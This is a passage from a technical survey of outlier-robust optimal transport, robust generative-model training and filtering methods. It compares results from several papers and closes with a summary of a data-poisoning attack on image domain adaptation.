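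Training may never reach that copy. If the generator starts near the clean data, the critic can rise through its full range anywhere in the empty space between the clean data and the outliers, and it is then flat around the generator's samples. Mukherjee and colleagues' training algorithm goes further and sets every plan entry above the ceiling to zero before it updates the generator. The protection therefore depends on where the generator starts and how far its samples stray during training, since reaching the outliers would lower the loss.

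### Estimating a mean and finding odd digits

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on their five-dimensional mean-estimation task. The true mean was 0 in every coordinate, and 20% of the 1,000 samples came from a Gaussian with a different mean. They set λ = 0.5 with squared distance as the cost, so the ceiling takes effect at a distance of 1. They compared the method with three GANs that earlier work had recommended for this task. These GANs are based on f-divergences, which compare densities and ignore distance.

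| Outlier mean, each coordinate | Shift of a plain average | Best f-divergence GAN | ROBOT | Unbalanced transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.117 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.261 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.106 | 0.10 |

The second column is 20% of the distance to the outliers' centre, and the last three give the average distance from the true mean over 30 runs. At the farthest contamination, ROBOT's error is 0.106, close to the error of about 0.08 that 800 clean samples would give. The f-divergence GANs did little better than a plain average at most settings, so they are a weak baseline. Unbalanced transport did as well as ROBOT except in the second row.

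ROBOT's error is largest at an outlier mean of 1, where the two groups overlap heavily. With heavy-tailed Cauchy noise instead of Gaussian noise, its advantage nearly disappears. At the farthest contamination, its error is 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the best competing method. On Gaussian data without outliers, it is no worse than ordinary transport.

The second experiment used the transport plan to find outliers. Mukherjee and colleagues took 10,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as a clean reference set. They matched it, pixel by pixel, with a second set of 8,000 digits from 0 to 4 and 2,000 from 5 to 9, and flagged the images that lost all their mass. The method labelled 89.7% of the second set correctly with Sinkhorn's algorithm and 85.9% with an exact solver. The best competing method, which flags images that vary in directions where the clean data barely vary, reached 81.9%.

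Labeling every image clean would have scored 80% accuracy, and most of the rival methods scored lower. The Sinkhorn version wrongly flagged 118 of the 8,000 ordinary digits and missed 950 of the 2,000 outliers. About nine in ten of its flags were therefore correct, but it found only about half of the outliers. The digit it missed most was 9, which resembles 4. The method also needs a trusted clean dataset, which someone fitting a generator to contaminated data usually lacks.

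### Statistical theory for the capped distance

Ma and colleagues supplied much of the theory missing from the original paper. Because moving any sample costs at most 2λ, capped W_1 is finite for every pair of distributions, even those with infinite or undefined means, for which W_1 may not exist. Capped W_1 never exceeds W_1 and approaches it as λ grows. When they moved one of 1,000 draws farther and farther away, the capped distance levelled off at 2λ/1,000.

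A finite ceiling also makes the distance between a sample and its source predictable. For n clean samples, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), that distance differs from its expected value by at most

σ · √(2t/n) + 4λt/n

where σ² is the average of min(d², 4λ²) over independent pairs of samples, so σ is at most 2λ. The comparable result for W_1 requires very light tails. If a share ε of the samples are outliers, they add at most 2λε to the deviation. The expected value itself still shrinks only as n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions, as it does for W_1.

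Ma and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a best-fitting parameter exists once the sample is large enough, and that it converges to the parameter whose model has the smallest capped distance to the source of the data. That source includes the contamination, as it does in Bernton and colleagues' result for ordinary Wasserstein distance. Nietert and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues don't bound the Wasserstein error of the fit.

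The triangle inequality gives a weaker bound. The contaminated and clean distributions are within 2λε of each other in capped distance, so if the model family contains the clean distribution, the fit is within 4λε of it. In the running example this bound is 0.4, which allows θ to be wrong by about 0.6. But a small capped distance does not guarantee a small W_1, because a generator can satisfy the same bound even if a few percent of its samples are extremely far away.

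The simulations are more encouraging. In one, each observation is the sum of ten log-normal variables, the exponentials of normal draws with mean γ, and the task is to estimate γ. For the outliers, Ma and colleagues raised γ from 0 to 1 or 4. With 1,000 observations and λ = 5, the average errors were:

| Share of outliers | γ for outliers | Capped W_1 | Ordinary W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.012 | 0.010 |
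| 10% | 1 | 0.037 | 0.086 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.017 | 0.195 |

(The paper labels these numbers bias, but they behave like average absolute errors, shrinking with the square root of the sample size even on clean data.)

The ceiling does almost no harm on clean data and nearly removes the effect of the distant outliers. It only halves the effect of the near ones, many of which are close enough to some part of the model that the cost of moving them falls below the ceiling.

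The gap is wider for Cauchy data, which have no mean. Without outliers, the error was 0.046 for capped W_1 and 1.55 for ordinary W_1. With 20% of the data shifted by 4, which is below the ceiling of 10, the capped fit was off by 0.46. These figures need some caution because Ma and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.003 for the capped fit on 100 clean observations, below the theoretical minimum of 0.02 for an unbiased estimate from a Cauchy sample of that size. Either the samples were larger or the search for the best parameter began near the true value.

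Ma and colleagues also applied the cap to domain adaptation, with a cost that combines the distance between inputs and the difference between labels. They generated 200 points from each domain and raised a tenth of the source labels by 2. Their program discards source points that lose all their mass, then predicts each target point's label from the remaining source points matched to it. In a plot, the predicted curve followed the target data more closely than the curve from ordinary transport, but the test used a single synthetic dataset with one input variable.

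### Averaging distributions that contain outliers

A Wasserstein barycentre is an average of several distributions. It is the distribution that minimises the sum of its distances to them, each raised to the power p. Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Robust Wasserstein barycenter*, replace the distance between points with min(d, λ), so their ceiling is λ instead of 2λ. They prove that, on a bounded space, a robust barycentre exists and the barycentres of increasingly accurate approximations converge to a correct one. The robust barycentre may not be unique, because the flat part of the capped cost removes the strict convexity that guarantees uniqueness in the ordinary case.

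They compute it by alternating between two steps. One finds the best masses for a fixed set of points, and the other moves each point to the position that minimises its capped cost to the mass matched with it. Neither step can increase the total. They tested this on 200 small images of nested ellipses with random specks in the upper right corner. The ordinary barycentre was blurred and shifted towards the specks, while the robust one had sharper edges and no obvious shift.

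In a simulation with 100 datasets, the outliers were whole datasets. Good datasets had means between −20 and 20, and bad ones between 30 and 70. Averaged over contamination levels from 0% to 25%, the estimated barycentre's Wasserstein distance from the true one, N(0, 1), was 6.6 with a ceiling of 20 or 30. It was 10.5 with a ceiling of 70, which is almost no ceiling, and 10.8 with a ceiling of 10. This makes sense because the gap between good and bad means runs from 20 to 30, and a ceiling of 10 is too low to distinguish many good datasets from bad ones. Even the best result is only a modest success, because its error is more than six times the true barycentre's standard deviation of 1.

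In the last test, Cheng and Liu averaged the distributions of daily returns for a set of stocks, some of which included implausibly large values. They cleaned the data with Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector that flags points random splits easily separate from the rest. The barycentre of the full data was 0.87 from the barycentre of the cleaned data under ordinary transport, and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any ceiling from 0.24 to 0.44. On these data, capping the cost gave nearly the same average as filtering first and using ordinary transport.

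## Filtering the data or changing the training loss instead of the transport problem

Removing the outliers before fitting makes it unnecessary to change the transport problem. Reweighted and partial distances do not penalise a flexible generator for copying the outliers. Filtering avoids this problem because the generator should then copy the remaining data exactly. A filter also works with any model, including diffusion models, whose training loss contains no Wasserstein distance to relax. However, filtering happens once, before training, so the model cannot recover a good sample that the filter discarded.

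### Medians of block averages

The critic in a Wasserstein GAN compares two averages, and a few extreme values can distort an average. A more robust substitute is the median-of-means, which splits the n samples at random into K blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the K averages. Each outlier can affect only one block, so if K is more than twice the number of outliers, most blocks contain no outliers and the median lies within the range of their averages.

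Staerman, Laforgue and colleagues (2020), in *When OT meets MoM*, put this estimate into the dual formula for W_1:

robust W_1(P, Q) = max over f of ( median-of-means of f under P − median-of-means of f under Q )

where f again has slope at most 1. This version tolerates any share of outliers below one half in each dataset. They also study two versions that compare blocks from the two datasets in pairs and take the median over the pairs. The cheaper of these uses each block only once, but the two datasets' shares of outliers must then add up to less than one half.

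More blocks give more protection, but smaller blocks have noisier averages. With 1,000 samples in the running example, 100 are outliers, so the guarantee needs more than 200 blocks, each with fewer than five samples. The function f(x) = x has an average of 0 on the clean data and 1.0 on the contaminated data. Its median-of-means is about 0.36 with blocks of four, and 0.21 with blocks of about two, the size given by the formula for K in Staerman and colleagues' proofs. Collecting more samples does not remove this error, because the averages of the blocks containing outliers all lie on the high side and push the median into the upper half of the clean blocks' averages.

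Staerman and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no median-of-means miracle". Their error bound shrinks with n only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than n. In that case, and if the clean data lie in a bounded region, the error falls as n^(−1/(d+2)), slightly slower than the usual n^(−1/d).

Their GAN splits each batch of real images into four blocks and updates the critic using only the median block. They tested it on data with 1.5% outliers. On CIFAR-10, with noise images as outliers, FID improved from 57 to 55.9. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, they used five classes as clean data and sandals as outliers, and FID improved from 13.8 to 13.2. These gains are small and could be due to chance, since each model has only one value.

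The method would also work less well with heavier contamination. At 1.5%, a standard batch of 64 contains about one outlier, which can affect only one of the four blocks, but at 10%, more than four in five blocks would contain an outlier.

### Filtering by variance

Spectral filtering finds outliers through the variance they add. A small group of outliers that shifts the mean far in some direction must also raise the variance in that direction. In the running example, the outliers raise the variance from 1 to 9.9. The standard algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, removes samples that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has more variance than clean data could have. Any remaining outliers can then do only limited harm.

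*Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) extends the method to data in which a fraction ε of samples are outliers and the others have moved by a small average distance ρ. Small shifts can add a little variance in many directions, so the algorithm sums the excess variance over all directions instead of checking only the largest. If the total is too high, it scores each sample by its squared distance from the mean, counting only the directions with excess variance. It then deletes each of the 6ε share of samples with the highest scores with a probability proportional to its score, and starts again.

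Suppose that the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction. With probability at least 2/3, the W_1 error on every k-dimensional projection of the data is then at most a constant times

√(kε) + ρ + sampling error

For k = d, the first term is the minimax rate for outliers, which minimising the partial distance also achieves. Unlike GAN training, the filter is guaranteed to run in time polynomial in n and d.

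The algorithm's constants suit the proof better than practice. As printed, it stops whenever the total excess variance is below 10¹⁰ · ε. If 10% of the data were at distance L, it would remove nothing unless L exceeded about 100,000 standard deviations of the clean data. A practical version needs a much lower threshold, which the proof does not cover.

Nietert and colleagues also revise their 2023 scheme for training predictors. They now filter the data first and then guard the predictor against distributions within an ordinary Wasserstein distance of the filtered dataset, instead of using the partial distance. If the loss depends on only k linear features of the data, the error from outliers grows with √k, and the full dimension d affects only the sampling error. A later paper, *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024), allows a stronger adversary, whose small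 shifts are limited only by their effect on k-dimensional projections.

### Keeping the subset farthest from the full dataset

Xu, Chen and Huang (2026) object in *Wasserstein Filtering* that spectral filtering assumes clean data with about the same variance in every direction. The sharper guarantees for light-tailed data do assume this, but the √(kε) bound needs only an upper limit on the variance. Choosing that limit is still a problem in practice, because if the clean data vary much more in some directions than in others, a limit that suits the widest direction lets outliers through in the narrow ones.

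Their own filter needs no information about the variance. It uses the sensitivity of Wasserstein distance to outliers as a way to find them:

filtered data = the subset of (1 − ε)n samples that maximises W_1(subset, full dataset)

Maximising a distance to the data may seem backwards, but the full dataset contains the outliers, and a subset without them is far from it. Suppose that the outliers form a distant cluster at distance L, and that the subset retains some of them, amounting to a fraction q of the full dataset. Outliers then make up q/(1 − ε) of the subset and ε of the full dataset, so the distance is roughly

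|ε − q/(1 − ε)| · L

For ε below one half, this is largest at q = 0, when the subset contains no outliers. With 1,000 samples in the running example, removing 100 gives approximately these distances:

| Samples removed | W_1 between the subset and the full dataset |
|---|---|
| all 100 outliers | 1.00 |
| 50 outliers and 50 random clean samples | 0.44 |
| the 100 lowest clean samples | 0.30 |
| 100 random clean samples | 0.11 |

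The margin narrows as the outliers come closer to the clean data.

Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so Xu and colleagues offer three approximations. SinkMarg leaves out one sample at a time, uses Sinkhorn's algorithm to compute the distance between the remaining samples and the full dataset, and removes the samples with the highest values. The formula for W_1 with outliers at a single point gives the exact distance as the sample's average distance to all the others, divided by n, so a table of pairwise distances would give nearly the same ranking without solving any transport problems. SinkMarg instead solves n of them, and on 70,000 images it had not finished after 24 hours. It also misses outliers that form tight groups.

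SinkWF adjusts the weights of all the samples together, keeping each between 0 and 1/((1 − ε)n), and then removes the samples with the lowest final weights. Sinkhorn's algorithm provides the gradient without extra computation, because the gradient is the dual potential, which also determines the weights in unbalanced transport. SinkWF needs the full n × n table of distances.

SlicedWF uses much less memory. It projects the data onto random lines, where sorting is enough to compute W_1, and averages the results. In high dimensions, few random lines point in a direction that separates the outliers, so SlicedWF needs many lines.

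Allowing intermediate weights does not change the best value. W_1 is a convex function of the weights, so its maximum occurs at a corner of the permitted region, and every corner is a subset with equal weights. However, gradient ascent can stop at the wrong corner. Equal weights on all samples give a distance of zero, the lowest possible value, so the program adds a little random noise to get started. If the noise gives a distant cluster slightly too much weight, the gradient at first raises that weight further. Xu and colleagues average over several random starts in most of their experiments. They prove that the gradient approaches zero under smoothness assumptions, but not that the search finds the best subset.

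The criterion also works only when there are enough outliers to affect the distance. In the smtp benchmark dataset, only 0.03% of the 95,156 samples are outliers, so ordinary variation among the clean samples affects the distance more than removing the outliers does. Xu and colleagues measured detection by AUC-ROC, the probability that a random outlier ranks as more suspicious than a random clean sample. SinkWF scored 0.58, little better than guessing, while a version of Isolation Forest that uses neural networks scored 0.93.

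### What the optimality proof assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that the exact filter achieves the minimax error rate, under assumptions that divide the outliers into two groups. Far outliers lie more than r from every clean sample, where r is the radius in the resilience condition, and near outliers lie within r of at least one.

The proof assumes that each near outlier can be paired with a different clean sample at most r away. Moving the near outliers to their paired samples moves each unit of mass by at most r, so they do little harm even if the filter keeps them. For far outliers, the proof assumes that some subset without any of them is farther from the full dataset than every subset that contains at least one. The filter then removes all far outliers by definition. Resilience bounds the error from the missing clean samples, and the total error is at most a constant times r, plus sampling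 error.

The second assumption therefore contains much of what needs to be proved. Xu and colleagues verify it for clean data spread evenly over a unit cube, with some outliers just outside the cube and the rest at a single point at distance L. With unlimited data, a fixed L is large enough. With n samples, their argument requires L to grow in proportion to n√d, because keeping one outlier changes the distance by only about L/n, while choosing different clean samples can change it by up to about √d. For 1,000 samples in ten dimensions, L would have to be in the thousands. A good fit doesn't require such a large L, since a single retained outlier adds only about L/n to the error.

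The bound on the filter's error holds in any dimension d. Xu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better under their assumptions, but this proof covers only d up to a constant multiple of about 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of contaminated data. At 15% contamination, 1/ε is about 7, while a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels.

### Diffusion models trained on filtered digits

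A diffusion model learns to generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Xu and colleagues trained one on 70,000 MNIST digits after masking either a random quarter or the top half of some images. They gave the filters the true share of masked images and measured FID against the unmasked originals. In the column without masking, the filters still removed 5% of the images. That test appears twice in their results, so the filters have two values for it.

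| Training data | No masking | 5%, quarter masked | 15%, quarter masked | 5%, half masked | 15%, half masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 12.45 | 17.23 | 21.13 | 12.13 | 14.85 |
| After SlicedWF | 11.25, 13.27 | 20.77 | 4.83 | 20.77 | 4.83 |
| After SinkWF | 10.13, 16.15 | 16.17 | 4.83 | 8.98 | 5.04 |

At 15% contamination, both filters identified the masked images almost perfectly, and FID fell to between a quarter and a third of its unfiltered value. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering greatly improves the generator.

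The other columns make that conclusion doubtful. SlicedWF also found practically all the masked images at 5%, yet its FID was 20.77, worse than without filtering. A perfect filter leaves only clean digits, so the models with FIDs of 4.83, 12.45 and 20.77 all trained on essentially clean data. They differed mainly in the number of training images, and the smallest dataset gave the best score. Differences between training runs must therefore be about as large as the effect of the contamination. The repeated values of 4.83 and 20.77 probably come from identical filtered datasets and random seeds, in which case they are not independent confirmations. The experiment shows that the filters can detect masked digits, but it does not reliably estimate how much this helps the generator.

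### Flow matching without the square

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. To train a model, one draws a noise vector x₀, a data sample x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, and forms the point

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

on the straight line between them. A network receives x_t and t and predicts the velocity x₁ − x₀. To generate an image, the program starts from new noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1.

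Many lines pass close to each point, so the velocity there is uncertain. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean velocity of these lines. Following the mean velocities reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, including any outliers.

*Euclidean Distance-based Flow Matching* (Heilmann and Ochs, 2026) minimises the average length of the error instead of its average squared length. The best prediction is then the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the possible velocities. As with the W_1 fit in the running example, a sample with a large error has no more influence on the fit than any other.

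How well this works depends on the local contamination probability γ, the probability that a line through a given point at a given time leads to an outlier. At t = 0, γ equals ε everywhere, because pure noise gives no information about where a line ends. Later, γ approaches 1 near the outliers and 0 near the clean data. Contamination shifts the mean velocity by γ times the gap between the mean clean velocity and the mean outlier velocity, which has no upper limit. Heilmann and Ochs show that, for γ below 1/2, it shifts the geometric median by at most

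C · 2(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)

where C is the average distance of the clean velocities from their own median. The factor multiplying C is 2.25 at γ = 0.1, 6 at γ = 0.4 and 51 at γ = 0.49. Once γ reaches 1/2, clean lines are no longer a majority at that point, and the bound no longer applies.

Their simplest example shows what this means for the generated samples. All the clean data lie at 0 and all the outliers at one point at distance L. Only two velocities are possible at each point, and the geometric median is the more probable one. Since γ starts at ε, every path first heads for 0. Let S be the component of the starting noise in the direction of the outliers, which is a standard normal number. Along a path to 0, the logarithm of γ/(1 − γ) is

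S·u − u²/2 − log((1 − ε)/ε), where u = L·t/(1 − t)

The first two terms reach their highest value, S²/2, at u = S. If S is positive and S²/2 exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), outliers become the local majority at some moment, and the path turns towards them and stays on that course. Otherwise it ends at 0. The share of generated outliers is therefore the probability that a standard normal number exceeds √(2 · log((1 − ε)/ε)):

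| Outliers in the data | Outliers generated with squared error | Outliers generated without the square |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 18% |

The distance L affects when a path turns, but not whether it does. Most outliers disappear, but the W_1 error still grows in proportion to L. Heilmann and Ochs extend the result to any clean distribution within a bounded region, with all the outliers at one distant point. As that point moves away, the ratio of the W_1 error to the point's distance is eventually no higher than the share in the last column.

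### The lost guarantee on clean data

A perfectly trained model reproduces clean data exactly when the loss is squared. Removing the square keeps this guarantee only in special cases, such as when the possible velocities at each point are spread symmetrically, so that their mean and geometric median coincide. This symmetry holds for Gaussian data. In other cases, the mean and geometric median can differ most where the velocity is hardest to predict.

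The two-point example also shows a risk, because the calculation is the same whether or not the second point is corrupt. If that point is a genuine category with 4% of the data, like the 40 images in 1,000 from earlier, the model generates it only 0.6% of the time. Real categories are not single points, so the reduction may be smaller, but the method tends to favour local majorities whether or not the minority is an error.

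Heilmann and Ochs found that removing the square did no harm on clean CIFAR-10. The average FID over three training runs was 3.70 with the square and 3.50 without it. However, the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are equally large, so this is not a demanding test for rare categories.

They then corrupted 5%, 10% or 15% of the images in seven ways. The results at 15% were:

| Corruption | FID with squared error | FID without the square |
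|---|---|---|
| Image replaced by random noise | 29.7 | 19.4 |
| Random pixels set to black or white | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Gaussian noise added | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Colours inverted | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Square patch of noise | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Motion blur | 8.5 | 10.4 |

This is the most reliable of the image experiments in this section because the order within each pair was the same at 5% and 10%, and most of the gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs.

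The protection against noise images is weaker than in the two-point example, where the share of outliers falls from 15% to about 3%. The FID of 19.4 is close to the 19.2 that squared error gives at 10% contamination, as if only a third of the outliers had been removed. This comparison is rough because FID does not measure the share of outliers.

When the outliers are blurred images, dropping the square makes the results worse. Heilmann and Ochs suggest that blurred images are too close to clean ones for the median to help. The change in the gradient may be another reason, since dropping the square has the same effect on it as dividing each sample's weight by the size of its error. Blurred images have little fine detail and are probably easier to predict than sharp ones, so they would gain influence at the expense of the clean images.

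### Other robust losses for diffusion models

Researchers had already tried robust losses on diffusion models, which usually learn to predict the noise in an image by minimising squared error. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, replaced the squared error with

δ² · ( √(1 + error²/δ²) − 1 )

which they applied to each coordinate separately. It behaves like a squared error when the error is much smaller than δ and like an absolute error when it is much larger. They lowered δ from 1 at the least noisy steps to 0.1 or less at the noisiest. Generation starts at the noisiest steps, where they considered the model most vulnerable to outliers, and ends with the least noisy ones, where squared error preserves fine detail. The reverse schedule gave the worst results.

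Khrapov and colleagues adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to seven collections of 6 to 17 images each and replaced up to 45% of the images with unrelated ones. At 45%, the scheduled loss kept the generated images more similar to the clean ones than squared error did in five of the seven cases. In the other two, the corruption had hardly affected the model trained with squared error, so there was little to gain. They also adapted a speech generator to 14 new voices, with four recordings of another speaker mixed into 16 correct ones. The scheduled loss made the worst samples more similar to the intended voice but barely changed the average similarity.

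Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, go further and let a sample's influence fall towards zero when its error is very large. They derive a family of losses from f-divergences between the correct denoising step and the model's step. Both steps are Gaussian, so each divergence depends on a single number m, the squared error times a factor set by the noise level. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the usual squared error. The Hellinger divergence gives the loss 4(1 − e^(−m/4)), which multiplies each sample's usual gradient by

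e^(−m/4)

This weight has the same exponential form as the weights in unbalanced transport with a KL penalty, but uses prediction error instead of transport cost. A third choice, the negative exponential divergence, reduces the weight slightly faster for large m. For small errors, all three losses are nearly identical.

They tested the losses on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of noise patches, blur, black and white pixels, and changes in contrast. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FID over three runs.

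| Corrupted images | Squared error | Hellinger | Negative exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35 ± 12 | 32 ± 2 | 32 ± 2 |
| 10% | 49 ± 11 | 41 ± 6 | 40 ± 4 |
| 20% | 68 ± 33 | 67 ± 28 | 62 ± 18 |
| 30% | 93 ± 30 | 92 ± 33 | 78 ± 20 |

The FIDs are high because the model was deliberately small and trained only briefly, so they are not comparable with Heilmann and Ochs's. The robust losses did better on average, but by at most 15 points, which is not convincing with only three runs and standard deviations of 20 to 30. Mixing the corruptions may also have hidden opposite effects, since Heilmann and Ochs found that their loss helped with noise and hurt with blur.

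Li and Dong also report that their losses clearly beat two standard alternatives, the Huber loss and a capped squared error. At 30% corruption, their losses had FIDs of 56 and 55, while the alternatives had 94 and 91. They used only one random seed for this comparison and did not tune the alternatives' thresholds. The Hellinger average of 92 came from this seed and two others, which must have averaged about 110, so a comparison on this seed alone cannot establish which loss is better.

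## Whether outliers are the samples that cost most to move

Unbalanced transport, partial transport and the capped cost all discard the samples with the highest transport cost. This works if bad samples have higher transport costs than good ones, an assumption that Balaji and colleagues build into their definition of an outlier. But the relaxed distances keep a bad sample if it lies close to what it is matched with, and they may drop a good sample if it lies far away.

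### Outliers that are cheap to move

*On making optimal transport robust to all outliers* (Fatras, 2022) studies outliers that lie closer to the target than the clean samples do. Suppose a dataset of wolf photographs is to be transported onto a dataset of dog photographs, and some of the "wolves" are mislabelled dogs. The mislabelled dogs barely have to move, because the target is full of similar pictures, while the real wolves have to move farther.

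Say that moving a wolf costs 1, moving a mislabelled dog costs 0.1, and 10% of the source photographs are mislabelled. By the law for a single sample under a KL penalty, the plan keeps a fraction e^(−1/τ) of each wolf and e^(−0.1/τ) of each dog:

| Penalty τ | Fraction of each wolf kept | Fraction of each dog kept | Dogs' share of the mass moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 21% |
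| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 91% |

Relaxing the marginal constraints therefore makes the contamination worse. Partial transport, set to leave out the correct fraction of 10%, leaves out only wolves. A cost capped at 0.5 flags every wolf as an outlier and no dogs.

Fatras demonstrates the effect with two sets of 75 points in the plane. Each set contains six outliers far from both sets and four close to the other set. Ordinary transport moved all the points. As τ decreased, unbalanced transport stopped moving the far outliers, and at the smallest values it moved only the near ones.

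The problem is most serious when the two datasets differ by design, as in domain adaptation or image-to-image translation. When the aim is to fit a model to data, the transport cost of clean samples falls as the fit improves, so the assumption that outliers cost the most to move may be wrong early in training but right later.

### A classifier that finds misplaced samples

Fatras's remedy is to train a neural network to tell source samples from target samples. If the network misclassifies a sample, the method treats it as an outlier.

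An ordinary classifier does not work here because it memorises the wrong labels. Fatras therefore gives the labels a weight of only 0.001 and penalises the network when a small change to the input changes its prediction. The program searches for the small change that alters the prediction most and trains the network to keep its prediction the same under that change. This smooths the boundary between the classes, so a few mislabelled dogs among many correctly labelled ones are classified as dogs.

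The classifier's output can be used for hard or soft weighting. Hard weighting deletes the suspicious samples and rescales the weights of the rest, after which any transport method can be used. Soft weighting keeps the suspicious samples but adds a term to their transport cost that grows with the classifier's confidence that they belong to the other dataset. A robust distance then discards them as it would distant outliers. Soft weighting changes the cost and therefore the dual, so Fatras uses only hard weighting for GANs.

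The most realistic test uses pictures of the digit 1. The source contains 1,700 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and 300 handwritten digits from MNIST, which are the outliers. The target contains 1,700 handwritten digits. Fatras trained a network to turn the target digits into source digits. With ordinary transport, and with partial transport at four different budgets, the network produced some handwritten digits. With either form of weighting, the classifier had found nearly all 300 outliers, and the network produced only house numbers.

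In a smaller test, Fatras used transport to pass labels from one set of handwritten digits to another. Pictures of clothing served as far outliers, and misplaced digits as near ones. Hard weighting was on average a little over 2 percentage points more accurate on the clean digits than the method of Mukherjee and colleagues.

### Models that start on top of the outliers

Fatras also tested the method on model fitting. One experiment used no generator and instead moved 3,000 points, step by step, to reduce their distance to a dataset of 2,700 photographs of women's faces and 300 images of random noise. The points started as the same kind of noise. Noise images remained at the end under ordinary and partial transport, but none remained under hard weighting.

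Partial transport fails here because it leaves twice as many noise images as ordinary transport would. With a budget of 10%, the optimal plan matches 300 of the starting points with the 300 noise images, moves 2,400 to faces, and leaves 300 where they are, so 600 of the 3,000 resulting images are noise. This result has a partial distance of zero to the data, but so would a result without any noise, and which of the two is reached depends on the starting position.

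This supports the earlier explanation that robust GANs avoid outliers because an untrained generator does not produce them. Robust GANs lose this protection when the outliers resemble the untrained generator's output.

Fatras's GAN experiment has the same design. The outliers in CIFAR-10 were outputs of the untrained generator with some noise added. The table gives inception scores, which are higher when a standard image classifier assigns each generated image to a class with high confidence and the images cover many classes. The middle column gives the score of the partial-transport GAN of Nietert and colleagues at the best of four budgets.

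| Outliers | Ordinary Wasserstein GAN | Partial transport, best budget | Partial transport with hard weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.98 | 4.07 | 4.80 |
| 10% | 3.48 | 3.92 | 4.95 |
| 15% | 2.89 | 3.36 | 4.99 |

Partial transport alone beat the ordinary GAN in only four of the twelve combinations of budget and contamination. Hard weighting was best throughout. (The paper describes its lead as more than 1% at every level, but the scores are not percentages, and the lead over the best rival at 5% contamination is 0.73 points.)

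However, the comparison favours the classifier. Its training set included 50,000 images from the same untrained generator, many of them much like the outliers. In the wolf and digit cases, the second dataset does supply such examples, but someone who trains a generator on photographs usually has no comparable sample of the outliers among them. Fatras also notes that the method can backfire when the two clean datasets overlap, because the classifier then removes good samples and the outliers gain influence.

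### Small distances and large harm

Robust statistics can tolerate near outliers because they cause little error. If a fraction ε of the samples are outliers, and each replaces a clean sample at most r away, the contaminated data are within ε·r of the clean data in W_1. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they let their filter keep near outliers. The minimax bounds of Nietert and colleagues hold wherever the outliers lie.

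Neither result covers all of Fatras's cases. A mislabelled dog is near the target but may be far from the clean wolves, so r need not be small. The minimax bounds also require a model family that excludes distributions with distant clusters, but 3,000 freely moving points can form any such cluster.

The reply also measures harm by Wasserstein distance, but the user may care about something else. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, if a function has slope at most K, its averages under two distributions differ by at most K·W_1. This bounds the damage to quantities that change gradually, such as average brightness. The bound is of little use for a classifier's decision, which can change abruptly between two similar images, or for a classifier trained on the contaminated data.

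*Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the difference can be. The attacker adds mislabelled images to the labelled source dataset, giving each digit the label of the next one, so a 1 is labelled as a 2. The added images come from the source domain in one version of the attack and from the target domain in the other. The number of added images is 10% of the number in the target dataset.

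They tested several methods that align the features of the two domains, though none based on robust transport. One of these, DANN, trains a second network to tell the domains apart and adjusts the features until that network fails. When adapting from MNIST to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, DANN reached 92% accuracy on clean data and 93% with mislabelled source images. With mislabelled target images, its accuracy was 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the classifier had learned the attacker's labels.

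The attack works because the network must give the added images their false labels, and real target images look just like them. The features of the target's 1s therefore move towards those of the source's 2s. The two sets of features still coincide, so the distance between them is small, but the wrong classes match. Mehra and colleagues prove a corresponding lower bound:

target error ≥ label mismatch − source error − distance between the features

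The mismatch is how much the two domains' correct labels differ for samples with the same features. Training reduces the last two terms, and once they are near zero, the target error is at least as large as the mismatch. The bound uses total variation distance, and Mehra and colleagues leave other distances to future work.

Smaller amounts of poison also did damage. CDAN, the second method in the table, is similar to DANN but also gives the second network the classifier's predictions.

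| Mislabelled target images added | DANN accuracy | CDAN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92% | 94% |
| 2% | 64% | 91% |
| 4% | 28% | 90% |
| 6% | 7% | 43% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |

If the full datasets were used, 2% is about 150 images, added to a source of 60,000. Networks pretrained on a large photograph collection were more resistant to the attack. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects, the full attack usually lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points, but rarely to near zero.

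Relaxing the transport problem would probably not stop this attack. The poisoned images are the source samples closest to the target, so a robust distance would discard most other samples before them. Fatras's classifier is more likely to stop it, since the images come from the other domain.

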